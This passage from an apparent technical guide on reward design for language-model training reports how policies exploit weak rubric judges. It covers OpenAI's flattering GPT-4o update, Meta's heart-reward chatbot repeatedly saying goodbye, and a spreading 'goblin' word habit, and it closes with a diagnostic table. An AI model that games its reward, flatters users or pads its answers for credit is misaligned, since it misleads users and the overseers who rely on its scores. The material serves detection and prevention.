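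Detecting small differences takes many comparisons. If the trained policy wins 60 of 100 decided comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be between 50% and 70%. The win rate also doesn't identify which part of the reward is at fault, although readers' reasons for their choices may help. AI judges are cheaper than people but can contradict each other, as they did over ProRubric's answers.

### Separate wrong verdicts from missing criteria

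If the reward rises while quality falls, the judge may be scoring the rubric's criteria incorrectly, or the rubric may leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, tested for each cause separately.

They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The training judge was either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as reference judges and applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between their verdicts and the training judge's came from the judges.

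Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with reference judges before training | Exploitation rate |
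|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

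The rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes. Suppose it gives 100 new credits, 39 of them wrongly. If it later gives only 60, again 39 of them wrongly, the rate rises from 39% to 65% because real progress has slowed. A developer should therefore plot the number of wrong credits as well as the rate.

The reference judges' reward confirms that progress stopped. In medicine, the reward for the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. The same model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, still well above the untrained model's 0.214. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to that score.

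The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a requirement that had several parts. In 35%, it only implied what was required, and in 29% it gave a related idea or mentioned the topic in general terms. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might therefore help with either judge, though the study did not test this.

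To look for missing criteria, the researchers asked the three reference judges to compare the final medical model from the strong-judge run with the starting model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
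| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose. The researchers did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so they have shown only a correlation.

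When judging without a rubric, the judges had instructions to score conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. These preferences are reasonable, but the instructions may have widened the gap. No human readers checked the overall result, and each training setup ran only once.

HealthBench's rubric scores did not reveal this problem, even though physicians wrote the rubrics. The trained model's rubric score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while its overall rating on the same benchmark, judged without a rubric, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A developer who trains on a rubric therefore needs at least one held-out measure that doesn't use a rubric.

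### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its instructions:

1. Give the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these answers when it sees the rubric.
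3. Calculate the same average for the same answers when it sees only the prompt.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

If the averages are −0.60 with the rubric and −0.90 without it, the gap is −0.30. A later gap of −0.15 would mean the policy has become more likely to write such answers without the rubric. These answers are a good target by the rubric's standards. In medicine with the weak judge, their average reference reward was 0.81, while the policy never scored above about 0.38 without the rubric.

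In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the reference reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the training judge's reward was highest at or just before the end of every run, so with the weak judge it never signalled that training should stop.

Stopping on time helped only a little here. Across three model sizes in medicine with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap lost at most 0.13 points of reference reward out of 100, while choosing the one with the highest training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

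The gap also can't show that the rubric is missing a criterion, because it measures progress towards answers written for that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

### Decide when to stop

A developer should set the stopping rule before training, so that a rising reward doesn't influence the choice. One workable rule is to stop when the main held-out score has stayed clearly below its peak for three checks in a row, and then return to the checkpoint at the peak. How large a drop counts as clear depends on the number of prompts and how much the score differences vary between them. If the score difference between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, the average over 300 prompts has a standard error of 0.014, so a drop of 0.01 could easily be noise.

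The rule also needs a minimum for each important aspect. For a summariser, the developer might reject any checkpoint whose faithfulness score on held-out data is more than 0.02 below the starting model's, however much fluency has improved.

The remaining checkpoint should then go through the blind comparison. If the starting model wins, earlier checkpoints are worth testing, but the reward probably needs to change before the next run.

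### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data.

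Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably made this worse by favouring agreeable answers.

Changes to the reward that look harmless when tested separately can add up to a problem. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one. One new signal scores the flattering answer 0.15 higher, and another scores it 0.10 higher. Adding either signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead, by 0.05 or 0.10, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

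Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users liked the update in a small A/B test, which compared versions of the model in real use. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and chose to launch because of the positive user data. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to validate people.

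The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers. The new reward measured much the same thing, so the test could not be an independent check on it.

Afterwards, OpenAI added flattery tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before launch. In a shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

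OpenAI's account does not prove that the new reward caused the flattery. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not report the weights or training curves for the separate rewards, or any results from retraining without the thumbs data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They also report that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was already too flattering. The April changes may therefore have worsened an existing problem.

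### Later disclosures about combined rewards

Unlike OpenAI, Meta published its reward weights. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks rather than three scores for the same text.

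| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. The researchers found this by reading conversations and counting the word. Neither the A/B test, which showed only more hearts, nor the average length, which changed by just 2%, revealed the problem.

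Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This is a gate like those in the previous section, but they did not test it.

OpenAI included a flattery score in the reward when training GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the flattery score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests with real users, the prevalence of flattery fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The card does not specify whether the same scorer produced the reward and these results. If one scorer produced both, OpenAI would need a different measure of flattery as a held-out check.

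OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much smaller quirk and a useful way to trace it. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI compared the scores each reward had given to training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets.

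That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the words became more common by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Some of the model's outputs had also become training examples for later models, which may have spread the habit. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. A developer who limits a reward to some prompts should therefore also monitor the model's outputs on other prompts.

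### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The combined reward rises while one aspect falls | The policy is trading that aspect for an easier one | Count score profiles and check how strongly each aspect correlates with the advantage |
| The training judge's score rises while a stronger judge's score falls | The training judge marks criteria wrongly | Have both judges mark the same texts criterion by criterion |
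| Judges prefer the trained model with the rubric and the starting model without it | The rubric omits something important | Collect reasons from blind comparisons, then add the missing aspect and repeat a short run |
| Texts get much longer or hit the length limit | Extra material earns reward | Add correct but unnecessary sentences to old texts and score them again, as in ProRubric's edit test |
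| A word or phrase spreads | One scorer favours it | For each scorer, compare texts for the same prompt with and without the phrase |
| Averages look good but readers find many bad texts | The policy mixes different kinds of lopsided text | Average each text's lowest score and count score profiles |
| One aspect never changes | Its scorer barely distinguishes texts, or other aspects dominate the reward | Plant known faults in good texts, then measure the aspect's spread within groups |
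| Most groups have identical rewards | A gate is too strict, or every text already passes | Count the passing texts for each prompt |
| Users like the new model but expert testers object | Quick approval favours flattery or another superficial habit | Ask the same question with users stating opposite opinions and see whether the answer changes |
| Held-out measures disagree | They measure different qualities, or one depends on length | Compare texts of similar length and have people rate them blind |
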